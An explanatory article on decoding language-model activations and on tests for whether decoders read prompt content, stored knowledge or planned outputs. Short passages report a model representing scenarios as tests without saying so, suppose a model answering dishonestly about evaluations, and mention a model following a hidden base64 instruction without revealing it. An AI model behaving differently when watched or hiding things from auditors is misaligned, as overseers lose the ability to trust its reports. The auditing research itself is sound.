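# Prompt contents, stored beliefs and intended actions as targets for decoding a language model's activations

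## Activation decoders and the three things they might recover

An activation decoder turns a language model's internal numbers, called activations, into a description or an answer to a question in ordinary language. Researchers build decoders because a model can use information that it leaves out of its written output. For example, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic applied one to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found signs that the model represented some scenarios as tests when its written output didn't mention this (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Activations depend on the text the model has received and on what it learned in training, and they help determine what it writes next. A decoder's output may describe any of these three things, and its wording seldom shows which.

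A model processes the sentence "My name is Maria Silva". A decoder then receives the numbers the model computed for those words and the question "What is this person's favorite food?", and answers that she likes pizza. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) ran experiments of this form in *Activation Oracles*. They invented 100 people, gave each a favourite food, drink, sport and so on, trained models on 500 short texts about each person, and then showed the models only a name.

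The word "pizza" does not appear in the sentence, so the decoder's answer could have several sources. The model may have learned the fact from the biographies. It may be about to continue the sentence with a remark about pizza, whether or not it has stored such a fact. The name may suggest a country, and the country a cuisine, although Karvonen and colleagues shuffled the foods among the people to break that link. The decoder may also have supplied the word as a guess, because pizza is a reasonable guess for anyone's favourite food. If the sentence had continued "and I love pizza", the decoder would only have had to recover the text.

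### What an activation depends on

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The weights are the numbers in those layers that training sets and that stay the same across conversations. The context window holds all the text the model can use at a given moment: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), the user's messages and the model's reply so far.

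Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, write out the computation for a transformer, the design that these models share:

$$h^0 = Ex$$

$$\hat h^{\ell} = \mathrm{MSA}^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}) + h^{\ell-1}$$

$$h^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat h^{\ell}) + \hat h^{\ell}$$

$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(P h^L)$$

Here $x$ is the sequence of tokens and $E$ turns them into vectors. MSA, the attention step, brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, while the MLP step works on each token separately. After the last layer $L$, the matrix $P$ and the softmax function give a probability for every possible next token. The plus signs mean that each layer adds its result to a running vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and from here on, "activation" means its value at one layer for one token.

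It follows that an activation is a function of two things only, the text up to that token and the weights:

$$h_i^{\ell} = F^{\ell}(x_1, \dots, x_i;\ \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. If the activation at "Silva" holds anything about pizza, the text or the weights put it there. The model's next words are not a further input to the activation. They lie downstream of it, and this is why a test for plans has to look different from a test for knowledge.

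Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower body of text, which changes $\theta$. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on their invented biographies. The target model is the one whose activations a researcher wants to read. The decoder is usually another copy of the same model. The methods differ mainly in how the decoder learns to use an activation and in who or what decides whether its answer is correct.

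### Patching an activation into a second prompt

The simplest decoders involve no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which the researcher runs the target model on the original prompt and stores one activation. She may then transform it, for instance with a linear map when the second model differs from the first. She runs a model on a second prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", up to a chosen layer, replaces the activation at the X with the stored one, and lets the computation continue. The model then generates text as though the stored activation belonged to the word in that position.

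SelfIE appeared at about the same time and works in much the same way. Its second prompt contains a placeholder followed by a request to repeat or summarise the message. In experiments on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta, Chen and colleagues used five copies of the placeholder, replaced them all at the third layer, and repeated the replacement for every word the model generated. They suggest this works because all layers add into the same residual stream, so the model can still interpret a vector from one layer at another.

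These methods don't require labels, but the words they produce are hard to trace to a source. Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the computation after the patch can add information that the activation did not contain. Suppose the second prompt is "The capital of X is", the activation comes from the word "France", and the output is "Paris". The activation may have contained only "France", with the later layers supplying the capital. Similarly, if a researcher patches Maria Silva's activation back into the model that learned the biographies, the activation could contain only her name, because the second run can retrieve the fact about pizza. Patching does guarantee that no further text from the original prompt enters after the patch.

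Chen and colleagues noticed a related trouble. An activation for Mount Everest might yield the sentence "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", in which only the first two words reflect the activation and the rest is what a language model tends to write after them. They therefore compute a relevancy score for each generated word $t_i$:

$$P[t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h] - P[t_i \mid I, t_{<i}]$$

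where $I$ is the second prompt, $t_{<i}$ the words generated so far and $h$ the activation. A word that is equally likely with and without the activation scores zero, and a reader can discount it. The score would not settle the pizza case, however. Inserting Maria Silva's activation would raise the probability of "pizza" whether the activation held the fact or only the name under which the second run looked it up.

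The main quantitative test in *SelfIE* measures how well the method recovers information from the prompt. Chen and colleagues used TextWorld, a generator of text-based games, to produce passages recounting a series of actions, then decoded the state of an object at the end of each passage. SelfIE recovered 60 to 80 per cent of this information, about as much as a probe (a small classifier that learns to predict one chosen property from activations) trained on 100 examples. Because the object's state follows from the passage, the result shows that SelfIE can recover something the model worked out from its prompt. It does not show whether SelfIE can also recover facts learned in training.

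Later work found untrained patching unreliable. In an appendix, *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports an attempt to recover the topics of scientific documents from the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. When the second prompt asked for the document's topic, the model answered that the document was empty. A prompt that began like a scientific abstract recovered some topic information, but 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* reports that explanations produced this way sometimes sound sensible but are entirely made up. It proposes training a small adapter, with a few thousand parameters, on vectors that already have a known description. The decoder is then trained on labels, so it matters where those labels come from.

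### Training a decoder on questions and answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) treated decoding as a supervised learning problem. Their method, Latent Interpretation Tuning, starts with a control prompt that gives the target model some trait, such as talking like a pirate. A stimulus prompt, which is an everyday user message, follows it. The researchers recorded the target model's activations as it processed both prompts. They used OpenAI's o1-preview to write 16,732 question-answer pairs about the control prompts, then fine-tuned a decoder to answer the questions correctly when given the activations. They read the activations at layer 15 of the target model and inserted them at layer 0 of the decoder.

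In some training examples, Pan and colleagues withhold the activations of the control prompt, so the decoder has to work from later tokens, to which attention has carried some trace of the instruction. This makes copying harder, but the correct answer still comes from the control text. They present their decoder as able to predict properties of the target model's future replies, and they also admit that no ground truth exists for what an activation contains. A model told to talk like a pirate usually will, so the label "it talks like a pirate" fits the instruction and the upcoming behaviour equally well. The training therefore doesn't distinguish a decoder that reports the instruction from one that reports the behaviour.

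An untrained copy of a model has never received a middle-layer activation in a position that normally holds a word, and training addresses this mismatch. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the mismatch as the reason for fine-tuning the decoder, and lists how far the learned translation generalises as a remaining problem. Results in practice have been mixed. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* includes no figures for LatentQA because the method could not be reproduced with LatentQA's released code and checkpoint, but Karvonen and colleagues trained their own working decoders on the same question-and-answer data.

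Karvonen and colleagues call their decoders activation oracles, and they wanted one decoder that would handle questions far from its training. The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations come from, one placeholder for each activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the target model's activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

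$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The double bars denote a vector's length. Dividing $v_i$ by its own length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by the length of $h_i$ scales it to match the oracle's activation at that position. If $v_i$ has length 200 and $h_i$ has length 10, the formula adds a vector of length 10 in the direction of $v_i$. The same oracle can therefore take activations from different layers without adjustment. The researchers add the vector because replacement, which Pan and colleagues had used, made the activations at the placeholders grow during training, by a factor of 20 when they inserted at the first layer and 100,000 at the second.

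The training set has about one million examples of three types.

| Training task | Examples | What the oracle has to answer | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | Which tokens came just before or just after? | The web page or chat log |
| Classification | 336,000 | A yes/no question, such as "Is this statement true?" | Labels in seven existing datasets |
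| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | A question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" | The pairs from Pan and colleagues |

When a decoder is trained to predict the tokens that come next, the correct answer is whatever followed in the web page or chat log. The target model might have continued differently, so the decoder is not necessarily learning to read the model's plans. Karvonen and colleagues suggest collecting the target model's own generations as an improvement for later work.

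The true-or-false questions differ somewhat from the rest because the text alone does not contain the answer. The oracle needs to know geography to answer no to "The city of Paris is in Italy". But the labels come from the dataset's compilers, so where the target model has a fact wrong, training still pushes the oracle towards the dataset's answer. The oracle also begins as a copy of the target model, with the same knowledge of geography in its own weights, so it could recover the sentence from the activations and then judge the sentence itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) raised this shortcut as a general objection, and others have since called it text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues took some account of it by giving the oracle a single activation in two thirds of the classification examples, because a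 full sequence makes many of these tasks solvable by reconstructing the text.

Their design helps with the pizza question because they train the oracle on activations from the original model and then apply it, unchanged, to a copy that has learned the biographies. The oracle's weights never held the fact about Maria Silva, so it cannot recover her name and then look the fact up. A copy of the biography-trained model could do so if it were used as the decoder without further training. The oracle can still guess, and Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles, which were not trained to express uncertainty, often answer even when their confidence is low.

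### Training a verbalizer and a reconstructor together

Every label in the table above presupposes that somebody knows what the activation ought to contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as the central limit of supervised decoders, since researchers can obtain such knowledge only for a narrow range of cases. Their natural language autoencoder replaces the label with a test of reconstruction. It has two parts, both made from copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a short explanation. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, receives the explanation and tries to produce the original vector. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

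$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)} \left[ \lVert h - AR(z) \rVert_2^2 \right]$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ the explanation, $AV$ the verbalizer and $AR$ the reconstructor. To make the number easier to read, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\ \lVert h - \bar h \rVert_2^2}$$

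The denominator is the error from always predicting the average activation $\bar h$. A score of 0 means the explanations do no better than that, and a score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. A score of 0.7 means the reconstruction error is 30 per cent of the denominator.

The reconstructor trains by regression on the explanations it receives, while the verbalizer trains by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer samples several explanations for the same activation, and those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error receive a higher reward. A penalty also discourages it from drifting far from its starting behaviour, because the loss doesn't otherwise require the explanation $z$ to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

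Reinforcement learning uses no labels, but the stage before it does. A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the target model produces nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tuned it on summaries. They cut passages of text off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe, from the text alone, the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to write those summaries from the activation at the final token, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This first stage reaches an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. They acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, and the verbalizer still writes in their style of short paragraphs under topic headings at the end of training. Because the summaries also include expectations about the coming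 text, a verbalizer's statement that a rhyme or a conclusion is coming may be an inference that any attentive reader of the passage could make.

A verbalizer trained on reconstruction could also succeed by copying the context. An activation is a function of the text and the weights, and the reconstructor starts with the layers that computed it, so an explanation that repeated the context word for word would give the reconstructor nearly everything it needs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that explanations sometimes quote sentences from the context, but they note that complete copying is impossible because explanations have fewer than 500 tokens and their training contexts are longer. A short prompt such as "My name is Maria Silva", however, would easily fit in an explanation. In principle, a reconstructor built from the model that learned the biographies could even restore whatever the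 activation holds about pizza from her name alone, in which case writing the word would do little to reduce the loss.

A high FVE also does not mean that every sentence in an explanation is true. Given a passage on Korean dynastic history, one explanation named a historical source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. A fluent statement that the activation does not support is usually called a confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from an explanation damaged reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average and with much noise. The share of false claims about the context stayed roughly level during training while the FVE rose. The researchers advise trusting broad themes over specific details, and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

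### Defining the targets by what an experimenter changes

Training for all these decoders relies heavily on text in the context window, either directly or through someone's description of it. A decoder may still pick up other information, but this reliance makes a method's name and the phrasing of its answers poor evidence of what it decodes. It is safer to define each target by an intervention, specifying what an experimenter would have to change for the decoder's answer to change with it.

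Prompt content is information that the text in the context window states or encodes. To test for it, an experimenter changes the prompt and leaves the weights alone. If "sushi" replaces "pizza" in "My name is Maria Silva and I love pizza", the output of a decoder that reads prompt content should change to match. The information need not be legible to a human reader. In one test in *Activation Oracles*, the target model receives a hidden instruction in base64, a standard way of writing text as a string of letters and digits, and follows it without revealing it. Anyone can decode base64, so the instruction counts as prompt content under this definition, although Karvonen and colleagues write that the prompt alone does not give it away.

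Stored knowledge is information in the target model's weights that the model can produce when the prompt does not contain it. To test whether a decoder recovers it, the experimenter keeps the prompt fixed and changes the weights. One copy of the model learns from its biographies that Maria Silva likes pizza, another learns that she likes sushi, and both process the same five words. Since the text is identical, a decoder that answers "pizza" for the first copy and "sushi" for the second must be using information from the weights. Karvonen and colleagues used an existing set of twenty copies of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, each fine-tuned to give hints about a different secret word without stating it. The prompt does not contain the word, so a decoder that finds the right one for each copy is using a difference in the weights. This result does not show what role the word plays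 in the model, because the fine-tuning taught each copy a word and a way of behaving at the same time.

Knowledge in this sense is also weaker than belief. A model has stored knowledge of Maria Silva's taste if it can produce "pizza" when asked what food she likes. It believes that she likes pizza only if it treats this as true across different questions and actions, such as when it answers a yes/no question correctly and orders pizza for her.

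A planned output is a later token, answer or action that the model's current state already favours and helps to cause. To test whether a decoder recovers it, the experimenter needs cases in which the prompts contain the same relevant information and the model has the same facts available, but it acts differently. These cases are harder to construct than those for the other two targets, because a model with the same weights and exactly the same text computes the same activation, apart from small numerical noise. If two rollouts (sampled continuations) from that point end differently, the difference came from random sampling, and no decoder could have read it in advance. The model's state therefore has to differ between the cases. For example, two prompts might both mention that Maria likes pizza and ask for a dinner suggestion, while an incidental difference in wording leads the model to recommend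 pizza after one and soup after the other. A decoder that returns "Maria likes pizza" both times has recovered a fact. If it returns pizza in the first case and soup in the second, before the model has written either word, its output tracks the coming action.

Even then, the decoder may have learned which wordings tend to come before soup. The definition requires a state that helps cause the output, so the experimenter must also alter the activation and check whether the output changes as predicted. Researchers call this steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to change the rhyme that Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write, and succeeded in roughly half of their attempts.

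A planned output belongs to one occasion, such as when a model is about to recommend pizza to Maria. A lasting goal is an outcome that the model's behaviour tends towards across many different prompts, such as when it steers conversations about travel, homework and back pain towards pizza.

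## Checking whether an answer could have come from the prompt

Decoders recover prompt content more easily than knowledge, plans or goals, so an auditor has to rule out the prompt as the source of an answer before concluding that the decoder recovered any of these. Suppose the target model processes a passage about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin. A decoder receives the activations and the question "What is the official currency?", and answers that it is the New Zealand dollar. The target model may well have represented the dollar, but the decoder is also a language model and can name the currencies of most countries, so it only needs to recover the words "New Zealand" from the activations. Recovering the prompt's text in this way is called text inversion, and even a partial reconstruction is enough here.

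A decoder that works this way can score well. Imagine that it recovers the relevant words 95 per cent of the time, and that its own knowledge leads to the same answer as the target model's 80 per cent of the time. If the two rates are independent, and the decoder never gets an answer right without the words, it will match the target model's answer in this share of cases:

$$0.95 \times 0.80 = 0.76$$

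The decoder scores 76 per cent with no access to the target model's knowledge, a score that could be mistaken for good but imperfect access. The score also rises as the decoder and target model become more alike. A decoder usually starts as a copy of the target model, so the two will agree on nearly every well-known fact, and the score will approach 95 per cent.

A decoder's errors are more informative than its total score. This imaginary decoder is wrong on every question where the two models' knowledge differs, whereas one that read the target model's knowledge would get many of those questions right. Benchmarks of common facts contain few such questions. Li and colleagues, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, suggest building a dataset from them.

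Activation oracles get a lot of practice at recovering nearby text because they are trained to predict it. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), Jakkli and colleagues tested the public oracles for Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and attributed many apparent successes to this training. When they asked an oracle for the preceding tokens in a chain of thought, it scored about 45 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and surplus words. A language model that saw only the text of the tokens whose activations the oracle received scored 19.5 per cent. For the following tokens, the scores were about 38 and 29.8 per cent, so the oracle's advantage was roughly three times as large for preceding tokens.

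Oracles trained to recover preceding text can keep doing so even when asked a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles on two million or three million examples of this task, then fine-tuned them to answer questions. On one evaluation, these oracles attempted to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question.

### What counts as privileged information

Li and colleagues call information privileged when someone can obtain it by inspecting a model's internal states but not through black-box access, such as prompting. This definition needs some care. With the weights fixed, an activation $h$ depends only on the text $x$, so it cannot carry more information than $x$ about any quantity $Y$:

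$$I(Y; h) \le I(Y; x)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Anyone with the text and the weights could run the model and compute the activation, so in a literal sense an activation never contains anything beyond the prompt.

An activation contains the result of work that a reader of the prompt may be unable to do or may not have done. A reader who has only the sentence "My name is Maria Silva" cannot work out that she likes pizza, because that fact is in the model's weights. Any competent reader can work out the product of a long multiplication from the prompt, but the prompt doesn't show whether the target model has computed it by a certain layer. Information can therefore be "privileged" only relative to a reader who lacks either the weights or the computation.

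If a decoder beats a text-only reader from another model family, its advantage may come only from something the target model learned and the other model didn't. Beating a second copy of the target model is a stronger result, because it means the activations supplied something that the copy did not produce from the same text and question.

An auditor could also ask the target model directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this for a model that may suspect it is being tested. After the conversation, the auditor asks the model whether the transcript came from an evaluation. They give two reasons for decoding activations instead. The question may lead the model to connect clues that it had not connected while writing, and the model may not answer honestly. They speculate that a verbalizer is less able to make new inferences because it receives a single activation instead of the whole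 conversation. Decoding can therefore be useful even when asking the model might have revealed the same information, but the auditor then has to show that the decoder isn't making those inferences itself.

### Giving the text to a model without activations

The first check is to give the original text and the same question to a model that receives no activations. If this text-only baseline does as well as the decoder, the decoder's score isn't evidence that it extracted anything beyond the text.

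Li and colleagues ran this check on six sets of questions that earlier papers had used to evaluate decoders. Each question is about something a short passage mentions: the currency of a country, the country a food comes from, the position or sport an athlete plays, the company behind a product, or the constellation that contains a star. They tested Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), the trained decoder of Pan and colleagues, and Patchscopes, which needs no training. LIT received the activations of every token in the passage. Patchscopes received only the last token's activation, but the researchers inserted it at each layer of the decoder and counted a success if any of the outputs contained the answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, this gave Patchscopes 32 attempts at each question. The researchers repeated both tests with activations from each of the first 15 layers and averaged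 the results.

On Llama, LIT and the text-only baseline both averaged 0.64, while Patchscopes reached 0.38 despite its extra attempts. On Ministral 8B, an open model from Mistral, LIT averaged 0.61, the baseline 0.68 and Patchscopes 0.27. In each case the decoder and the baseline started from the same model, so LIT had much the same general knowledge as the baseline, plus access to the activations. If the activations had supplied much that the text lacked, LIT should have scored higher than the baseline.

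The averages on Llama are equal, but the results differ by task. LIT did better on the athletes' positions (0.66 against 0.59) and sports (0.84 against 0.76), both statistically significant differences, and worse on the origins of foods. The average gives each task the same weight, although the food task has 36 examples and the two athlete tasks together have 2,432, about two thirds of the total. Weighting every example equally would put LIT ahead on Llama (about 0.71 against 0.66) but leave it behind on Ministral (about 0.66 against 0.69).

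A lead of seven or eight points is hard to interpret, because small choices in the set-up can shift scores by as much. Li and colleagues marked an answer correct only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, which penalises a wordy baseline more than a decoder trained to answer briefly. They also found that rewording the questions lowered LIT's accuracy by 0.044 on average, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw shifts of up to 10 per cent from simple rewordings in their own question-answering oracles. Running the Patchscopes jobs one after another instead of in parallel raised the average on Llama from 0.38 to 0.49. The lead on sports also reversed on Ministral, where the baseline scored 0.83 against 0.78.

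A tie with the baseline does not prove that a decoder used text inversion. LIT might have read the dollar straight from the target model's activations, and a model with the same general knowledge would still have tied with it, so the task cannot distinguish the two routes. Li and colleagues point out that these tasks can show whether the target model has discarded information about its input by a given layer.

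The same limit applies to the five evaluations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to track their natural language autoencoders during training. They acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all five, and they use the scores only to compare one autoencoder with another. This use is reasonable because a rising score shows that the explanations carry more information, but a rising score doesn't show that a reader of the transcript would have missed that information.

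A text-only model can also serve as a filter. Jakkli and colleagues collected about 2,300 points at which Qwen3-32B changed course while reasoning through a problem, and asked an oracle to explain each change. About 10 per cent of the oracle's outputs were both correct and specific. The researchers then removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, which left about 5 per cent of the original set, or roughly 100 cases. These are the best candidates for answers that draw on information beyond the text, though a stronger text-only model might have removed more of them.

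In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to build this check into training by using questions that are hard to answer from the text but plausibly answerable from the activations. The resulting oracle gave more specific answers on AObench, the test suite they released with it, but they call the overall capability gains from their new training methods marginal.

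### Reconstructing the text from the activations

The text-only baseline shows what someone could answer from the original passage. But a decoder receives activations instead of the passage, and these might preserve too little of the wording for text inversion to work. The second check tests this by training a model to reconstruct the passage from the activations, then giving the reconstruction to an ordinary language model and asking it the question.

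Li and colleagues trained their reconstruction models on 8.8 million short passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text, using activations from layer 15. They scored the reconstructions with BLEU, which compares short sequences of words in two texts and gives 100 for a perfect match. Reconstructions of passages from the relation tasks scored about 95 on both Llama and Ministral when the models had the activations of every token, which is close to word for word. The better of two reconstruction models scored only 13 when it had a single Llama activation.

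The table below gives accuracy on Llama. In both columns for reconstructed text, an ordinary copy of Llama answered the question without seeing any activations.

| Task | Examples | LIT, all activations | Original text | Text reconstructed from all activations | Patchscopes, one activation | Text reconstructed from one activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
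| Country of a food | 36 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

When the text is reconstructed from all the activations, answers based on it score within a point of answers based on the original on every task, and they equal or beat LIT on four of the six. An activation decoder could therefore have achieved LIT's scores on those four by text inversion alone. The results were much the same with activations from layer 7, and on Ministral the reconstructed text fell short of LIT only on the athletes' positions.

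The exceptions on Llama are again the two athlete tasks. Li and colleagues write that inversion always wins when both methods use the same layer, but their figures contradict this. At layer 15, LIT scored 0.68 on positions and 0.83 on sports, still well above the reconstructed text. Long-winded answers from the ordinary copy of Llama might explain some of the gap. But the researchers also tried a copy of Llama trained on the same questions and answers as LIT, with text in place of activations. It should have learned to answer as briefly as LIT, yet it scored even lower, at 0.52 and 0.39. Something in the athletes' activations may have helped LIT, such as a sport the target model had already inferred from a name, but the experiment doesn't establish what it was.

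The results are more mixed for a single activation. Reconstructed text beat Patchscopes on currencies, foods and products, but did clearly worse on constellations and both athlete tasks. The comparison favours Patchscopes, which had 32 attempts and an average over 15 layers, while the reconstruction used only layer 15. When Li and colleagues restricted Patchscopes to one attempt at layer 15, its scores fell to between 0.06 and 0.16. The reconstructed text then beat it on every task except constellations, where the two were within a point of each other.

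Even reconstructions this poor can support some correct answers. One passage included "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005", and the reconstruction from a single activation described a team moving to the Emirates Stadium instead. Both are soccer grounds, so a reader could still name the sport correctly. But the original phrase doesn't mention soccer. If the activation led the reconstruction model to another soccer ground, it may have encoded the sport, which the target model would have had to supply from its weights. The reconstruction would then not be a pure substitute for the prompt. Li and colleagues consider this kind of leakage unlikely because they trained for exact reconstruction. That argument is convincing when the reconstruction is nearly perfect, but less so at a BLEU score of 13.

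### Running the decoder without activations

A decoder can sometimes answer correctly without using the activations or the prompt, for example by guessing that somebody's favourite food is pizza. The third check is to run the decoder on the question alone and see how often it gives the same answer. Chen and colleagues' relevancy score applies this idea to individual words.

A decoder's answer can also come from the wording of the question. Li and colleagues gave LIT the activations for the passage about the New Zealand coin and added to the question that the official currency must be the shekel. LIT answered that it was. When they suggested the forint more tentatively, LIT answered that the currency was the New Zealand dollar instead. An auditor who asks whether a model is hiding something and gets a yes therefore needs to know how often the decoder answers yes to that question regardless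 of the activations.

Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem. Jakkli and colleagues gave an oracle four possible explanations for why a model had changed course in its reasoning, and it chose the right one 66 per cent of the time. Random choice would score 25 per cent. But a language model given only the probed words, such as a full stop followed by "Wait", scored 47 per cent, so the options must have made the right answer much easier to guess. The test had 15 questions, and the oracle got about three more right than the language model did.

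Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard the lack of a specific question as an advantage of autoencoders. A verbalizer always gets the same general instruction, while an oracle gets a question and can invent a plausible answer to fit it. One of their oracles, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about how memorable a brand name was. When a verbalizer mentions that a user seems to be Russian, the idea did not come from a question. A verbalizer can still guess from whatever text it recovers, so the lack of a specific question removes only one source of error.

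A trained decoder may behave strangely when the activations are left out, because its training included few or no empty inputs. A fairer test substitutes activations from an unrelated passage. If the answer stays the same, it came from the question or from the decoder's learned tendencies. In one case, removing the activations even seemed to help. Jakkli and colleagues' oracle sometimes revealed more without them on topics that Chinese models censor.

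### Keeping the probed tokens and changing the earlier text

A decoder that passes these checks might still rely on the words nearest to the probed token. The fourth check keeps the probed tokens identical and changes something earlier in the context. Attention carries information forward, so the activations at those tokens can still differ. A decoder that only recovers the words at that point will give the same answer both times.

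Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems for this purpose. In one pair, the first version says a swimming pool is 25 metres long and 10 metres wide, while the second gives only its floor area, 250 square metres, even though the solution needs the length and width. They had Qwen3-32B work on both versions of each problem and picked out 54 neutral phrases that occurred naturally in both sets of solutions, such as "That means we only need to". They then gave an oracle only the activations on those phrases and asked it whether information was missing.

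The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified the missing item, and it reported missing information in 59 per cent of the cases where the problem was complete. Its answers seem to have depended on the neutral phrase and the question, and hardly at all on the problem that the target model was solving.

Another possible explanation is that the activations on those phrases did not encode that a fact was missing. A model may represent that the pool's length is missing when it reads the problem, but not at every later phrase. To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to train a probe on the same activations. If the probe could tell the complete problems from the incomplete ones, that would suggest the information was present and the oracle failed to report it.

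Oracles sometimes miss information that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles fine-tuned in ways that left them unable to name particular concepts. An oracle without the extra fine-tuning could still recover the concept from the same activations, and a linear probe could find it inside the failing oracle. Removing some of the failing oracle's middle-to-late layers restored the answer. The failing oracle usually gave a confident answer, which an auditor could easily have taken as evidence that the concept was absent.

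A second experiment by Jakkli and colleagues shows how hard it is to interpret a positive result. They took cases where an oracle had correctly explained why a model was about to change course, then planted a different mistake earlier in the reasoning without changing the probed tokens. In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. The original reasoning used an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked the last digit. The oracle's explanation changed to match, as it should if it were reading the model's state. But the words "units digit" appeared just before the probed tokens. Across 15 edited solutions, every correct update repeated a keyword from that position.

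If the decoder's answer changes when the prompt is edited, the decoder has recovered something from the context, even if no nearby keyword reveals the edit. Had the oracle reported that the pool's length was missing, it might have recovered the earlier sentence about floor area and itself inferred the omission. This check can therefore rule out copying from nearby words, but it cannot show that the decoder has decoded the model's knowledge or plans.

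### A change that the text did not show

The best evidence against a pure text-inversion account also comes from Jakkli and colleagues. They steered a model with a vector for talking like a pirate, increasing its strength from 0 to 1.0, and asked an oracle at each step whether the model was behaving strangely and what it was thinking about. At a strength of 0.15, the text was almost identical to the unsteered text, and a language model that read it found no change, but the oracle detected the shift. By 0.5, the model was writing thoroughly like a pirate. At 1.0, it wrote only a string of fours, and the oracle returned nothing.

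Steering breaks the rule that the text and the weights determine the activation, because the experimenter adds a third ingredient:

$$h' = F(x;\ \theta) + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the pirate vector and $\alpha$ its strength. Neither the text $x$ nor the weights $\theta$ contain the added vector, so even a perfect reconstruction of the text would not have revealed it. An oracle that detects it must be responding to something else in the activations.

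This is a real but narrow success. The training data for these oracles includes many questions about system prompts that give the model a persona, and talking like a pirate is a standard example. The added vector may resemble the trace that such an instruction leaves in the activations. If so, the oracle recognised a familiar kind of prompt content, even though the prompt itself was absent. The experiment also used only one vector, chosen because it represents one clear concept. A fact stored in the weights or an intended answer might leave a fainter or less familiar trace. Steering tests therefore show that a decoder can detect information that isn't in the text, but stored beliefs and intended actions still need separate tests.

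### Why error rates for the text do not carry over

Explanations from natural language autoencoders mix statements about the text, which anyone with the text can check, with statements about what the target model is thinking. An auditor might hope to measure a decoder's reliability on the statements that are easy to check and apply the same figure to the rest.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did so for Claude Opus 4.6. They had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims from each explanation, compare them with the passage and grade how specific they were. Haiku made some mistakes, but its results support their advice to trust broad themes over details. They also decoded the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims repeated at several of these tokens were more likely to be true. They state that these results apply only to claims about the input text, not to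 claims about the model's cognition.

To see why the restriction matters, suppose a set of explanations contains 90 claims about the text and 10 about the model's thinking. A checker tests only the claims about the text and finds that 72 are true. The measured accuracy is 80 per cent, and it would be the same whether the other 10 claims were all true or all false.

The verbalizer's training also gives reason to expect the two rates to differ. It first learned to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which were probably accurate when they described the passage. But Opus 4.5 was also instructed to focus on what a language model "must be thinking about" at the end of the passage, which it could only guess. The verbalizer therefore learned to describe thinking by imitating guesses. Reinforcement learning may correct some of them, but the reconstruction score does not separate guesses from descriptions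 of the passage.

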